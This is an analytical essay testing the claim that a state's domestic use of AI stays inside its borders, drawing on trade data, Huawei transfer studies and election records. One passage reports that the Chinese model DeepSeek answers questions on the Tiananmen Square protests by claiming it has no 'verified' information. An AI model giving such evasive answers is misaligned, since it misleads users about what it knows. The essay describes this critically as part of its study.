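# Does one nation's domestic use of advanced AI stay inside its borders?

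## The claim that domestic AI stays domestic, and how to test it

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) on their own populations, for example to match faces in camera footage against lists of wanted people and to decide which posts stay online. Democracies do some of this, but in China the purposes are more openly political. *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption* (Peterson and Hoffman, 2022) reports that Chinese police keep lists of "key personnel", including people who petition the government, and concentrate surveillance on them.

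One view is that if a state that governs this way came to lead the world in AI, its own people would suffer for it and everyone else could carry on much as before. This is the containment claim: a state's domestic use of AI affects only, or almost only, its own society. The evidence against it is spillovers, which are effects, intended or not, that one state's domestic use of AI has on people in another country.

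The claim can take three forms. In the strictest, domestic AI has no foreign effects, and a single well-documented spillover would refute it. A more cautious version is that foreign effects exist but are small compared with domestic ones. Testing it requires measuring effects as well as finding them, and the comparison can make large foreign harm look minor. China has about 1.4 billion people, so its use of AI could harm only a few per cent as many people abroad as at home and still harm tens of millions. The most permissive version allows foreign effects of any size, provided they occur only where another government chooses them, for example by buying a system or copying a law. An effect that no foreign government chose, such as the harassment of a critic who has moved abroad, would refute it.

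"Chooses" can mislead here, because the people who live under a system are not the ones who buy it. Pakistan's government chose its foreign surveillance equipment, and a journalist interviewed for Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) had no part in that choice. He said that after he published a story on corruption, the authorities went to people he had spoken to and asked why he had called. He now goes months without speaking to his family.

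### Who holds the claim

Nobody prominent in this debate seems to defend outright the claim that domestic AI stays domestic. The closest thing to a plain statement of it is a reader's comment on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, that authoritarianism is "mostly a domestic question rather than foreign". The same reader listed entrenched power among the dangers of AI, so the comment was hardly a considered defence of the claim. The post itself addresses a different question. It compares a Chinese victory in AI with an American one and concludes that the Chinese one "wouldn't be much worse".

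Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* separates three fears that American writers treat as one: that China would take over Western governments, that its wealth and prestige would lead other countries to copy its institutions, and that its regime would become impossible to overthrow. Panickssery argues against the first, noting that China has one foreign military base and one mutual-defence treaty, spends 1.7% of its output on its armed forces compared with America's 3.4%, and has little history of crusading overseas for an ideology. This evidence doesn't address the second fear, and institutions that spread through prestige are a spillover. Panickssery also raises the objection that a European in 1895 could have dismissed American industrialisation on the same grounds and would have been wrong. Readers who replied to the essay took this further, arguing that a weak state looks peaceful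 whatever its intentions and that China already presses foreign companies over how they refer to Taiwan.

So the best case for containment has to come from parts that different people have defended separately.

The strongest part of the claim is that buyers choose freely. *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism* (Weiss, 2020) argues that demand for surveillance technology, and the way governments use it, depend more on local politics than on Chinese strategy. Saudi Arabia, for instance, has bought from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and also from American, British and Japanese firms. Tanzania's president suspended a large Chinese-backed port project over its terms. *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?* (Mueller and Yoo, 2023) takes a similar view of internet standards. In 2019 Huawei proposed a new core protocol for the internet, called New IP, which critics saw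 as a way to export censorship. The paper argues that China already censors effectively without New IP and that commercial motives explain the proposal equally well. Objections from other states defeated the proposal.

Most of this dispute is about motive. Weiss argues that selling surveillance systems differs from campaigning to remake other countries in China's image, while critiques such as *China's Threat to Global Democracy*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, argue that ideology and geopolitics are intertwined in Beijing's strategy. Motive matters for predicting what Beijing will do next, but much less for deciding whether spillovers exist, since a firewall blocks the same websites whatever its seller intended.

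A second part of the claim is that influence campaigns reach few people. Weiss called China's efforts on foreign social media "nascent" and thought its heavy-handedness was losing it support in Taiwan and Hong Kong. That was a fair reading in early 2020, but language models can now write such material in large quantities, so the judgment needs fresh evidence.

The remaining part of the claim is that the leading authoritarian state professes non-interference. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or intervene in other countries' internal affairs, and called on AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. Such a promise is easy to make, and even a sincere promise to obey local law protects nobody where that law permits abuse. Myanmar's capital has 335 cameras bought from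 Huawei, and Peterson and Hoffman report that the military junta removed the country's protections against warrantless surveillance. A supplier could therefore follow the Chinese principle there and still enable warrantless surveillance.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company, makes the opposing claim, warning that an AI frontier led by the Chinese Communist Party "could dramatically strengthen repression around the world". The political scientist Jeffrey Ding replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that going from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold everywhere is "a big leap". He quoted Yoo and Mueller, who doubt that an internet built around state sovereignty would make governments more repressive online unless they were already authoritarian. This view is close to the permissive version of containment, but it does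 not rule out a large effect on governments that are already authoritarian, which are the most likely customers.

### Six channels

A spillover needs a route across the border, or channel. There are six to examine.

The most visible route abroad is the sale of tools. In 2023 Pakistan replaced its national web firewall with one built on technology from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company. Amnesty International believes the product is a commercial version of the "Great Firewall" that censors the internet inside China. Domestic use and foreign sales seem to be connected in AI itself as well. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, economists who assembled a database of trade in facial recognition, wrote in the Taipei Times in 2024 that China's industry had benefited from the state's demand for surveillance and from access to large government datasets.

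A government can learn from another country's example without buying its technology. Tanzania passed cyber security laws in 2015 that mirrored China's, and an official later spoke enviously of China's home-grown social media. Weiss offers this as an anecdote, and it is little more than anecdotal evidence.

A state's operations abroad target foreigners, or its own critics living among them. For example, the Chinese government has backed efforts on social media to discourage foreign support for Hong Kong and Taiwan, and Weiss traces these efforts to insecurity at home.

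Information and models can carry one country's restrictions to users in another. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek, when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests, answers that it has no "verified" information. A user in Nairobi or Lyon who asks the same model can get the same answer.

Spillovers can also be accidental. The same author considers the possibility that Chinese officials posted to AI companies to watch for a system slipping out of control would keep quiet for fear of being labelled troublemakers, and is reminded of Chernobyl. The comparison is also apt because fallout from Chernobyl spread across Europe even though the reactor served a domestic grid.

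National power is the loosest of the six. A state that builds a strong AI industry for domestic purposes may still use that strength against other countries. Anthropic's example is its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first access to it and could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. Ding sees some validity in this argument but notes that China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities are ambiguous about who must follow them. It is also debatable how much of such an effect comes from *domestic use* of AI rather than AI capability in general. Without a link to domestic use, the example is evidence about great-power competition and only indirectly about whether the effects of domestic use stay inside a country's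 borders.

### What would have happened anyway

Showing that a tool crossed a border isn't enough, because the importing country might have had a similar tool anyway. Amnesty International found that the first version of Pakistan's national firewall, installed in 2018, used technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company since renamed AppLogic Networks. Sandvine pulled out in 2023, and technology from the Chinese company Geedge replaced it, with components from Niagara Networks in the United States and Thales in France. Without Geedge, Pakistan would still have had a national firewall for five years, so China can't be blamed for all of the country's web censorship.

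The quantity that matters is the additional effect, the part of an outcome that would not have happened if this supplier or example had been absent. For a sale it can be written as

additional effect = A − [p × B + (1 − p) × C]

where A is the outcome with the actual seller, B the outcome with a substitute, C the outcome with no seller at all, and p the chance that a substitute would have stepped in. Take invented numbers. A firewall lets a government block 1,000 websites that it could not otherwise block (so C is zero), and there is a 90% chance that a rival would have sold the same system. The seller's additional effect is then 1,000 − 900, or 100 websites. If the rival's product could block only 600, the additional effect rises to 460. Both the presence of a substitute and its quality count.

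We don't know p for Pakistan after 2023. One supplier had just left, which suggests that fewer companies were willing to sell. If so, Geedge's contribution was larger than the earlier history implies. The old equipment might also have kept working, though poorly, without Geedge.

Two sellers can each truthfully point to the other and call their own additional effect small, yet if both withdrew, the government might have no firewall. Calculating one supplier's effect therefore tests a claim about one state, but it can't show that the trade as a whole is harmless. The same applies to democracies. Pakistan's separate system for intercepting calls and messages uses technology from Utimaco, a German company, supplied through an Emirati one, and Amnesty International says the system can monitor more than four million people at once.

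Weiss raises two further difficulties. Governments that buy surveillance systems differ from those that consider them and decline, so a simple comparison of the two groups may reflect the political differences that led to the purchase. Also, without the technology, a government might have used informers and beatings instead, in which case the technology changed the method of repression more than the amount.

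### Five questions for every channel

The channels leave very different traces, from shipping records to laboratory experiments, so it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. How good is the evidence? A customs record can prove a delivery without showing that anyone switched the equipment on. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that imports of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest go together with less fair elections, and they decline to read this as cause and effect. They take both as results of a regime's pursuit of control.
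2. How large is the measured effect? The cautious version of containment stands or falls on this, and for several channels nobody has measured it.
3. Did a substitute exist? A review from the Institute of Development Studies, *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, found little direct evidence that Chinese surveillance products have more authoritarian potential than other suppliers' products.
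4. Would more capable AI remove the present bottleneck? Anthropic argues that repression has always depended on human enforcers and that powerful AI may end the dependence. Ding expects slower change, since electricity took decades to transform armies. A channel that carries little today may do so because of a limit that is about to go, or because of one that AI doesn't touch.
5. Can the effect be reversed? Ecuador installed a Chinese monitoring system in 2011 and began investigating its abuses under the administration that took office in 2017. The American company Perplexity offered a version of a DeepSeek model that had undergone further training to remove the censorship. A regime that uses surveillance to win every later election would be harder to undo.

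### Scoring regimes

Much of the statistical evidence depends on sorting countries by how democratic they are. The two main datasets for this are Polity and V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy). Polity gives each country a yearly score from −10 to +10, based on how it selects its leaders, what constrains them and how open political competition is. By convention, countries scoring −6 or below are autocracies, those scoring +6 or above are democracies, and those in between are mixed regimes. For V-Dem, several thousand country experts rate specific practices, such as whether elections are clean or the press is free. A statistical model then combines their ratings into indices from 0 to 1, adjusting for some experts being harsher than others.

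Researchers often group autocracies with weak democracies and compare them with mature democracies, reasoning that a weak democracy holds elections but has courts, legislatures or newspapers that can't reliably stop a government from misusing a camera network. The strength of those checks seems to matter. Peterson and Hoffman report that Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 facial recognition cameras in 2017, but that the authorities there don't use all their features because French law bans real-time facial recognition. Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, likewise found that the effect of Huawei's technology transfers depends on a country's existing political institutions.

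An average across shaky democracies and settled dictatorships can hide a large effect in the democracies if there is none in the dictatorships, where there may be little freedom left to lose. The democracies matter more for the containment claim, since a foreign tool could push them into dictatorship.

### Who leads now

As of December 2026, American companies have the strongest AI models and Chinese companies have the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In May, Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies, put the American lead at several months or more but called such estimates uncertain. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes China as dominant in open-source models. No authoritarian state therefore leads the world in AI overall, and there is no data on what one would do to its neighbours.

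The available evidence is limited because it comes largely from a state close behind the leader, and from older tools such as cameras and web filters, whose spread never depended on having the best language model. Estimates based on it could be too low for a future leader with far more capable systems, or too high if cheap hardware and easy credit explain much of what people attribute to AI leadership. The exception is facial recognition, an AI technology that China already exports to more countries than the United States does.

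## Trade records: who sells surveillance AI and who buys it

Official trade statistics can't show who exports facial recognition because their product codes include none for AI. Economists' knowledge of China's lead over the United States comes from a database built from company announcements and news reports. Beraja, Kao and colleagues compiled it and used it in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* to study which governments buy from whom, and when. They first circulated the working paper in 2023 and revised it in April 2025. It has not yet appeared in a journal, but according to Kao's website, the American Economic Review has invited them to resubmit it.

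### Building the database

The economists started from a 2019 index of governments' purchases of AI surveillance technology, compiled by Steven Feldstein at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Its bibliography lists 1,300 sources covering 75 countries. They used software to extract the seller, buyer and year from each source, and research assistants checked the results by hand. Only 313 of the sources described a deal.

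Carnegie had one full-time researcher and volunteers working on the index, and called it a snapshot. To look for deals it had missed, the economists searched the website and press coverage of every company in the index. This gave them 15,351 sources to read and raised the count to 1,377 deals. Carnegie meant the index to warn about surveillance states, so it might still have focused most on the companies that supply them. The economists therefore took a list of 2,878 surveillance AI companies from Capital IQ, a commercial database, and repeated the search for every company they hadn't yet covered.

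The finished database holds 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, in which 36 countries sold to 136. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215, together less than a third of the total. China also made the most "smart city" deals, with 158, followed by Germany with 124. This category is the closest to safe city systems, which are packages of cameras, networks and command centres sold for policing.

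Counting deals is a crude way to measure this trade because each deal counts once, whatever its size. A Huawei safe city system in Laos counts the same as Bosch's security equipment for the bridge that links Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau. The database also includes sales to private companies, on the reasoning that many of them are subcontractors for governments. It has prices for only about 5% of the deals. Among those, the median contract is worth about the same whether the seller is Chinese ($22.5 million) or not ($21.5 million), but the prices don't show how many cameras the money bought.

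Deals that both sides kept quiet are missing from the data. To check their method, the economists reread 206 sources about Google that the software had rejected and found only two real deals. This suggests that the software rejects few real deals, but the check can't reveal sales that nobody announced. Leaked contracts are a better source for those.

### How far China leads

Among the 100 largest economies, the focus of the analysis, China sold surveillance AI to 83 and the United States to 57. But China exports a lot of goods of all kinds, so its lead might have nothing to do with surveillance. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared AI with other frontier technologies, such as robots, drones and genomics, which they matched to 16 product codes in United Nations trade data. They tested whether China's position is stronger in surveillance AI than in these other technologies.

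The calculation is a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. Each observation combines a possible exporter, a possible importer and a technology:

trade = β₀ + β₁ × China + β₂ × AI + β₃ × (China × AI) + controls + error

Here "trade" is 1 if the exporter sold that technology to that importer and 0 if it didn't. "China" is 1 when the exporter is China, and "AI" is 1 when the technology is surveillance AI. The controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. The coefficient β₁ measures China's general strength in frontier exports, and β₂ measures how much more or less common trade in AI is than other trade, regardless of exporter. The interaction term, β₃, measures what is specific to China's AI exports.

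Suppose, as a made-up example, that China sells robots to 60% of countries and surveillance AI to 50%, while a typical other exporter sells robots to 40% and surveillance AI to 5%. China's figure is 10 percentage points lower for AI than for robots, and the other exporter's is 35 points lower. The interaction term is the difference between these two gaps, 25 points, or 0.25.

The actual estimate is 0.474, or 47 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.030. The standard error measures how much chance could have moved an estimate. As a rule of thumb, an estimate less than two standard errors from zero could be due to chance. Controlling for shared borders, languages or legal systems barely changes the figure, and using only the deals from Carnegie's sources lowers it only to 0.444.

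China's advantage is real, but 47 points overstates its lead over serious competitors, because the "rest of the world" in this comparison consists mostly of countries that export no surveillance AI. When the economists compare China with the United States alone, the interaction term falls to 0.172.

The data are also mismatched, because the AI deals come from announcements and the other trade comes from official statistics. The comparison works only if announcements cover Chinese deals and other countries' deals about equally well. American companies might prefer not to advertise sales to dictators, although some do, and the paper reproduces an American company's press release about a deal with Kuwait. Dropping all American exports raises China's estimate slightly, to 0.494, so underreporting of American deals can't explain the result. Journalists may also look harder for Chinese deals than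 for Japanese ones, for example, and nothing in the paper rules that out.

### Which governments buy

Beraja and colleagues classify countries with a Polity score of 7 or higher as mature democracies and group all other countries together.

| Average deals per importing country, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies (48 countries) | Autocracies and weak democracies (52 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| From all suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
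| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies buy more surveillance AI than other countries, as expected given their greater wealth. China supplied about a quarter of the announced deals in autocracies and weak democracies, and less than a tenth of those in mature democracies. Most of the remaining deals in autocracies and weak democracies came from countries other than the United States. Governments that want surveillance AI therefore have many suppliers to choose from, so China's customers might have bought similar systems elsewhere. But they may also be the customers whom other suppliers would have refused or overcharged.

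The paper describes China's deals as split almost equally between the two groups. Its averages imply that about 60% went to autocracies and weak democracies, which make up 52 of the 100 countries, so in raw numbers China's sales lean only slightly toward them. About a quarter of American deals went to the same group.

The tilt toward less democratic buyers looks stronger in a regression that tests, one exporter at a time, whether a country favours such buyers more in surveillance AI than in other frontier technologies. For China, the interaction term is 0.222, or 22 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.103, so the plausible range is wide, from about 2 points to about 42. For the United States, the estimate is −0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero. Surveillance AI is also the only frontier technology in which China's exports favour less democratic buyers.

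Beraja and colleagues test two explanations for the tilt in China's exports and find little support for either. Countries that receive more Chinese aid are no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI. Limits set by American companies don't explain the tilt either. Of the 23 American companies in the database, Microsoft, IBM and Google have announced limits on such sales, starting with Microsoft in 2018. But American exports leaned toward mature democracies even more in deals from before 2018. China's tilt is less certain for that period, at 0.166 with a standard error of 0.099.

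A third possible explanation is that autocracies and weak democracies tend to be poorer. The economists reran the analysis, replacing regime type with each of 167 other characteristics of the importing countries in turn. National income per head above the median is associated with a 24-point lower tendency to buy surveillance AI from China, a difference about as large as the effect of regime type. The main regression controls for the total size of an economy but not for income per head, so the apparent effect of regime type may partly reflect poorer buyers' need for cheap technology.

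If a poor dictatorship buys Chinese cameras because of their price rather than political affinity, that doesn't show that the effects of China's domestic AI use stay inside its borders, and it could even be evidence that they don't. A government that can't afford German cameras might have bought none if Chinese ones weren't available. In that case, the Chinese sale has a large additional effect.

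### Purchases in years of unrest

Beraja and colleagues tested whether governments buy more facial recognition in years of protest, which governments would have little reason to do if they bought it mainly to manage traffic or catch thieves. The researchers took about 18 million records of unrest from GDELT, a project that uses software to classify events in news reports from around the world. Their loose definition of unrest covers riots and mass violence, but also demands, rejections and expressions of disapproval.

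They then compared each autocracy or weak democracy with itself in other years, after removing trends common to all countries. In years when unrest was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher, a country was 7.3 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI from China. The standard error is 4.1 points, so the estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Adding controls for each country's trend, total trade and GDP raises the estimate to between 9.4 and 9.7 points, which just meets the threshold.

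Purchases weren't rising in the two years before unrest, which makes it less likely that some slower change was driving both purchases and unrest. But the data are annual, so a contract signed in March is grouped with a riot in October of the same year, and the data don't show whether the government was reacting to trouble or preparing for it.

Two comparisons support the political reading. Mature democracies didn't buy more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. Among autocracies and weak democracies, imports of Chinese weapons rose along with imports of surveillance AI, but Chinese investment in infrastructure and construction didn't. Greater Chinese attention to countries in turmoil therefore doesn't fully explain the pattern.

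The comparison with American suppliers is weaker than the paper suggests. Beraja and colleagues report no matching rise in imports from the United States, but their estimates for American exports range from 0.110 to 0.236, with standard errors of around 0.14 or 0.15. American companies made so few sales to these countries that the estimates are compatible with both no rise and a rise as big as China's.

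### From police contracts at home to sales abroad

These exports are evidence against the containment claim only if China's domestic use of surveillance AI contributed to them. The proposed link is a home-market effect, in which companies become strong exporters of whatever their own country buys in large quantities. Chinese police are the big domestic buyer of facial recognition, and they also supply the surveillance video that companies need to train their software.

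In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts for those won by 7,837 facial recognition companies, and found 28,023 from the police and related agencies. When unrest in a prefecture (an area roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings) was one standard deviation higher, the local police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter.

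Fast-growing places might have both more protests and more technology, so the economists also predicted unrest from the weather and from whether protests were happening elsewhere in China that day. Thunder and rain affect whether people protest, but they give a police department no other obvious reason to buy software. The predicted unrest also led to more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger (0.35 to 0.38).

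The software also seems to have limited unrest. Where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more of it, the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce that effect.

A company that won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years than it otherwise would have, about five of them for commercial customers. Before the contract, such companies had not been releasing software faster than others.

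A contract brings money, reputation and political connections as well as data, so it isn't obvious that the data made the difference. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, separated them by comparing police contracts with one another. Some came from prefectures with many surveillance cameras and therefore gave access to a lot of video, while others came from prefectures with few. Companies with the data-rich contracts went on to release about two more commercial products over three years. The paper's model of why this happens has two equations:

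commercial software = F(d, p, s, n₁)

government software = G(d, p, s, n₂)

Here d is government data, p is private data, s stands for tools that serve both purposes, such as systems for managing large datasets, and n₁ and n₂ are the staff and equipment assigned to each kind of work. An engineer working on a police system can't work on a product for shops at the same time, so a police contract could easily have reduced commercial output. But d appears in both equations because the same video, or an algorithm trained on it, can be used in both products. In the data, this benefit outweighed the loss of engineers' time.

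The evidence is weakest for the last step, from better products to foreign sales. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja and colleagues, compares companies whose first government contract was in a place with recent unrest. Those hired by the police were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than those hired by another public body. But only 1% of the companies with such police contracts ever exported, which can't be much more than a dozen firms. The estimated increase can be larger than that 1% because the calculation gives more weight to companies with more subsidiaries, so the effect probably comes from a few large groups.

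The economists claim only that repression has contributed to Chinese innovation in AI, not that it is the main cause, and they mention subsidies, tax breaks and programmes to recruit talent as other causes. Nobody has estimated what share of China's exports would disappear if its police had never bought facial recognition. The home-market effect is still the best available evidence that this trade is a spillover from domestic use. It also applies beyond China, since any country whose police buy enough surveillance AI, and share enough data with the companies that make it, could develop an export industry.

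### Elections and regime change in the importing countries

To see whether purchases of surveillance AI were followed by harm, Beraja and colleagues examined how elections changed in 46 autocracies and weak democracies between 2005–2007 and about 2020. Their index draws on NELDA, a dataset that records details of each national election, such as whether the opposition could run, whether the media were biased, whether there was violence and whether monitors attended.

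Countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw their elections deteriorate more. An increase of one standard deviation in these imports is associated with a fall of 0.556 on the index (standard error 0.209). That is a large fall, since the average gap between mature democracies and all other countries is only about 0.7.

The results are less consistent across the parts of the index. The largest fall, 0.774, is in peaceful elections, a component that counts riots, protests and deaths around the vote. The economists selected imports from years of high unrest, so turbulent elections in the same countries are not very surprising. The estimate for fair elections, which covers things like banning or harassing the opposition, is 0.091 with a standard error of 0.340, so there is no clear change in either direction. In a second test, which follows countries year by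 year, fairness does decline after imports and unrest coincide, but not after imports without unrest.

Two other results make it hard to blame Chinese technology in particular. When the economists count only smart city deals, where governments are the explicit buyers, the fall shrinks to 0.206 with a standard error of 0.240, so the true figure could easily be zero. For American surveillance AI, the fall is 0.671, which is if anything larger than the Chinese estimate, though noisier, with a standard error of 0.360. Governments that are tightening control seem to buy from whoever will sell, and more of them buy from China.

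This fits the economists' interpretation that a regime's pursuit of control leads to both the purchases and the worse elections, not that the purchases cause the worse elections. Testing whether the cameras have an effect of their own requires a different research design, like the one used in studies that compare countries before and after a Huawei project.

The paper compares how often countries became consolidated democracies. Of the 21 countries that imported an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during high unrest, 1 did (5%), compared with 5 of the 23 that imported less (22%). This appears to be strong evidence that the technology helps autocrats stay in power.

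The difference in democratisation rates rests on six countries out of 44. Only one of the six was a heavy importer, so one more would have doubled the heavy importers' rate. If imports had nothing to do with democratisation and the six were scattered at random among the 44, the heavy importers would include one or none of them about 11% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which also counts equally improbable results in the opposite direction, gives a probability of about 19%. Researchers usually require less than 5% before they reject chance as an explanation.

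A sample this small can't show that the technology is harmless either. The records stop in 2021, and more than half of the deals date from 2018 or later. Most of the systems had therefore been in place for less than four years by then, which is shorter than many presidential terms.

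## Statistical studies of what imported systems do to repression

Carter and Carter, political scientists at the University of Southern California, studied what happened to online repression after governments received projects from Huawei. Theirs is the most serious attempt to separate the effect of imported equipment from the intentions of the governments that buy it.

### Who received Huawei projects

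The data come from AidData, a research group at the College of William & Mary in Virginia that tracks Chinese development finance. It recorded 153 Huawei projects worth about $1.6 billion in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Communications projects account for about 90% of the value. The largest is a $300 million credit to Indonesia's state-owned telephone company in 2009. The median project is worth $1.2 million, slightly more than a 2014 package that put 20 cameras at 10 points in Kampala, Uganda's capital.

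When Carter and Carter controlled for population, income per head and Chinese aid, among other things, a country's regime type did not predict how much it received from Huawei. Populous countries, poorer countries and countries that already received Chinese aid got more. Without those controls, Huawei appears to favour autocracies. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom, rates only one of the 20 largest recipients "Free", according to *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary from CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford University. If Indonesia is left out, nearly 70% of the money went to autocracies.

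Beraja and colleagues, by contrast, found that China's exports of facial recognition lean toward autocracies and weak democracies. Both results can be true because they concern different goods. Any poor, populous country needs a telephone network, whoever governs it, and Huawei's equipment can be 30% cheaper than its competitors'. Facial recognition for the police appeals more to a government that fears its own citizens. Beraja and colleagues also measured AI exports relative to exports of other technologies, so AI exports can lean toward autocracies even if telecoms exports don't. Income per head, which the main regression on AI trade leaves out, could still explain some of the difference.

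Huawei's equipment can therefore strengthen dictators even if the company doesn't seek them out, because the effect depends on how each government uses the equipment.

### Estimating what would have happened without Huawei

Recipients are poorer and more populous than other countries, so their repression might have risen faster anyway. A common remedy, difference-in-differences, compares changes in repression between recipients and non-recipients instead of levels. It works only if repression in both groups would have followed parallel paths without the transfers, which nobody can check.

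Carter and Carter used generalized synthetic control, a method that doesn't need parallel paths. In simplified form, the model is:

repression = effect × transfer + controls + (sensitivity × common trend) + error

A common trend is something that moves repression in many countries at once, such as the spread of smartphones. Each country has its own sensitivity to it. There can be several such trends, and the method infers both the trends and the sensitivities from the data. The controls include protests, coups, presidential elections, national income and access to electricity. The calculation has three steps:

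1. Use countries that never received a transfer to estimate the common trends and the influence of the controls.
2. For each recipient, take only the years before its transfer, at least five of them, and find the sensitivities that best reproduce its actual record.
3. Project the model past the date of the transfer to get the repression expected without it. Subtract this from the actual repression, then average the differences across recipients and years.

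Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country used to react half as strongly as average to a common trend. After the transfer, the trend raises repression by 0.6 points in a typical country, so the model predicts a rise of 0.3 points in this one. If repression there actually rises by 0.7 points, the estimated effect of the transfer is 0.4 points.

Carter and Carter used a variant called matrix completion. It treats the unknown "no transfer" outcomes as blank cells in a table of countries and years and fills them in from patterns in the other cells, including those for the recipients' earlier years.

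Countries in the comparison group could buy from Ericsson or any other supplier, so the estimate is closer to Huawei's additional effect than a comparison with having no network would be. It still assumes that, without Huawei, recipients would have found substitutes like those other countries found, which a poor country might not have been able to afford.

### Estimates for autocracies and democracies

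The outcomes are country experts' answers to four V-Dem questions: how often the government blocks political websites, how often it shuts down the internet, how thoroughly it monitors political content on social media, and how likely it is to arrest someone for posting criticism. V-Dem reports the answers on a scale centred roughly on zero, rather than the 0-to-1 scale it uses for its indices. Carter and Carter reversed the scale so that higher numbers mean more repression.

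They ran the analysis separately for autocracies and democracies, dividing them at 0.42 on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy. They also tried five minimum transfer sizes, from $250,000 to $10 million. The table shows the results, with standard errors in brackets, for transfers of at least $1 million, which 34 countries received.

| Outcome | Effect in autocracies | Effect in democracies |
|---|---|---|
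| Internet filtering | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.077 (0.052) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) |
| Arrests for online content | 0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) |

All four estimates for autocracies are more than two standard errors from zero, and none of those for democracies is.

The filtering estimate, 0.399, is about 18% of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy. The average autocracy scores 0.94 on filtering, about the same as Uganda in 2021, and the average democracy scores −1.28, close to Canada or Germany, so the gap is 2.22. Carter and Carter put the effect at 20% to 25% of the gap for filtering, shutdowns and monitoring, and about 10% for arrests. For filtering, only the estimate for transfers of $10 million or more reaches that range, at 22%. For the other outcomes, the regime averages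 for 2000 in Carter and Carter (2024), *Online Appendix*, imply about 26% for shutdowns, 21% for monitoring and 9% for arrests. The published range is therefore a fair summary, though slightly high for filtering.

The effects also seem to grow. They phase in over one or two years, then stay stable or rise slowly. Ten years after a transfer, the rise in shutdowns is about 35% of the gap, though only countries that received equipment early can contribute to that figure.

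In democracies, Carter and Carter found "no clear or consistent evidence" of harm, which isn't the same as finding no harm. Filtering rises slightly at every size of transfer. For transfers of at least $250,000, the estimate is 0.140 (standard error 0.059), which is statistically significant, and three of the other four filtering estimates are significant at the looser 10% level. Even 0.140 is only about 6% of the gap between regimes. A possible effect on monitoring is harder to dismiss, because the estimate for democracies is about half the one for autocracies and is so imprecise that the true effects could be equal.

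The estimates for autocracies and democracies differ by about three standard errors for filtering and shutdowns, about two for arrests, and less than one for monitoring.

### How well the estimates survive checks

Repression in the recipient countries may already have been drifting away from the model's predictions before Huawei arrived. To test for this, Carter and Carter hid some of the years before each transfer and had the model predict them, a procedure known as a placebo test. They found no significant gap between prediction and reality for any of the four outcomes. They also report a stricter test, which starts from the assumption that there is a gap. A low p-value would be evidence against a gap, but theirs range from 0.16 to 0.33. So there is no sign of an earlier drift, but there could have been one too small for these data to detect.

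Tests on earlier years can't account for a government that changes its plans in the year of the purchase. A president who expects a hard election, for example, might order a new network and a wave of censorship at the same time. The controls for protests, coups and elections capture some of this, but they can't measure a government's plans. This is the main reason to read the estimates as plausible rather than proven effects.

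Carter and Carter tested whether internet growth in general could explain the result by giving dictators more to censor. They repeated the analysis with internet use, broadband subscriptions and fixed telephone lines in place of Huawei transfers, and found no significant effect on repression. The broadband estimates are too noisy to mean much, but those for internet use are precise enough to rule out an effect on filtering as large as Huawei's. They conclude that Huawei is distinctive. Its effect certainly differs from that of internet growth in general, but they didn't test Ericsson, Nokia or Huawei's Chinese rival ZTE, so network equipment from any supplier that asks few questions about its use might have the same effect.

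The V-Dem scores are experts' judgements, and an expert who reads about a big Chinese contract might assume that surveillance has increased. If so, other kinds of Chinese involvement should appear to raise repression too. The article reports no evidence of this, but its appendix includes some statistically significant effects of this kind. Carter and Carter estimate that in autocracies, Chinese official finance raises arrests by 0.186, nearly as much as Huawei transfers do, and monitoring by 0.309, while development aid raises shutdowns by 0.179. Chinese state loans pay for some Huawei projects, so the categories may overlap, but biased experts could produce the same pattern. The filtering result is least open to this objection, since no other form of Chinese involvement has a significant effect on filtering in autocracies.

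The next check replaced V-Dem with Freedom House's separate ratings of internet freedom for 2011 to 2023, which cut the sample from more than 1,300 yearly observations to about 300. After transfers of at least $1 million, autocracies lost about 3.2 points on a 100-point scale. The fall came from obstacles to access and violations of users' rights. The rating for limits on content, which covers blocked websites, didn't worsen, so Freedom House's data don't support the filtering result. Democracies gained 1.8 points, but they lost 3.2 points when Carter and Carter lowered the minimum transfer to $250,000, so this check gives little evidence about democracies.

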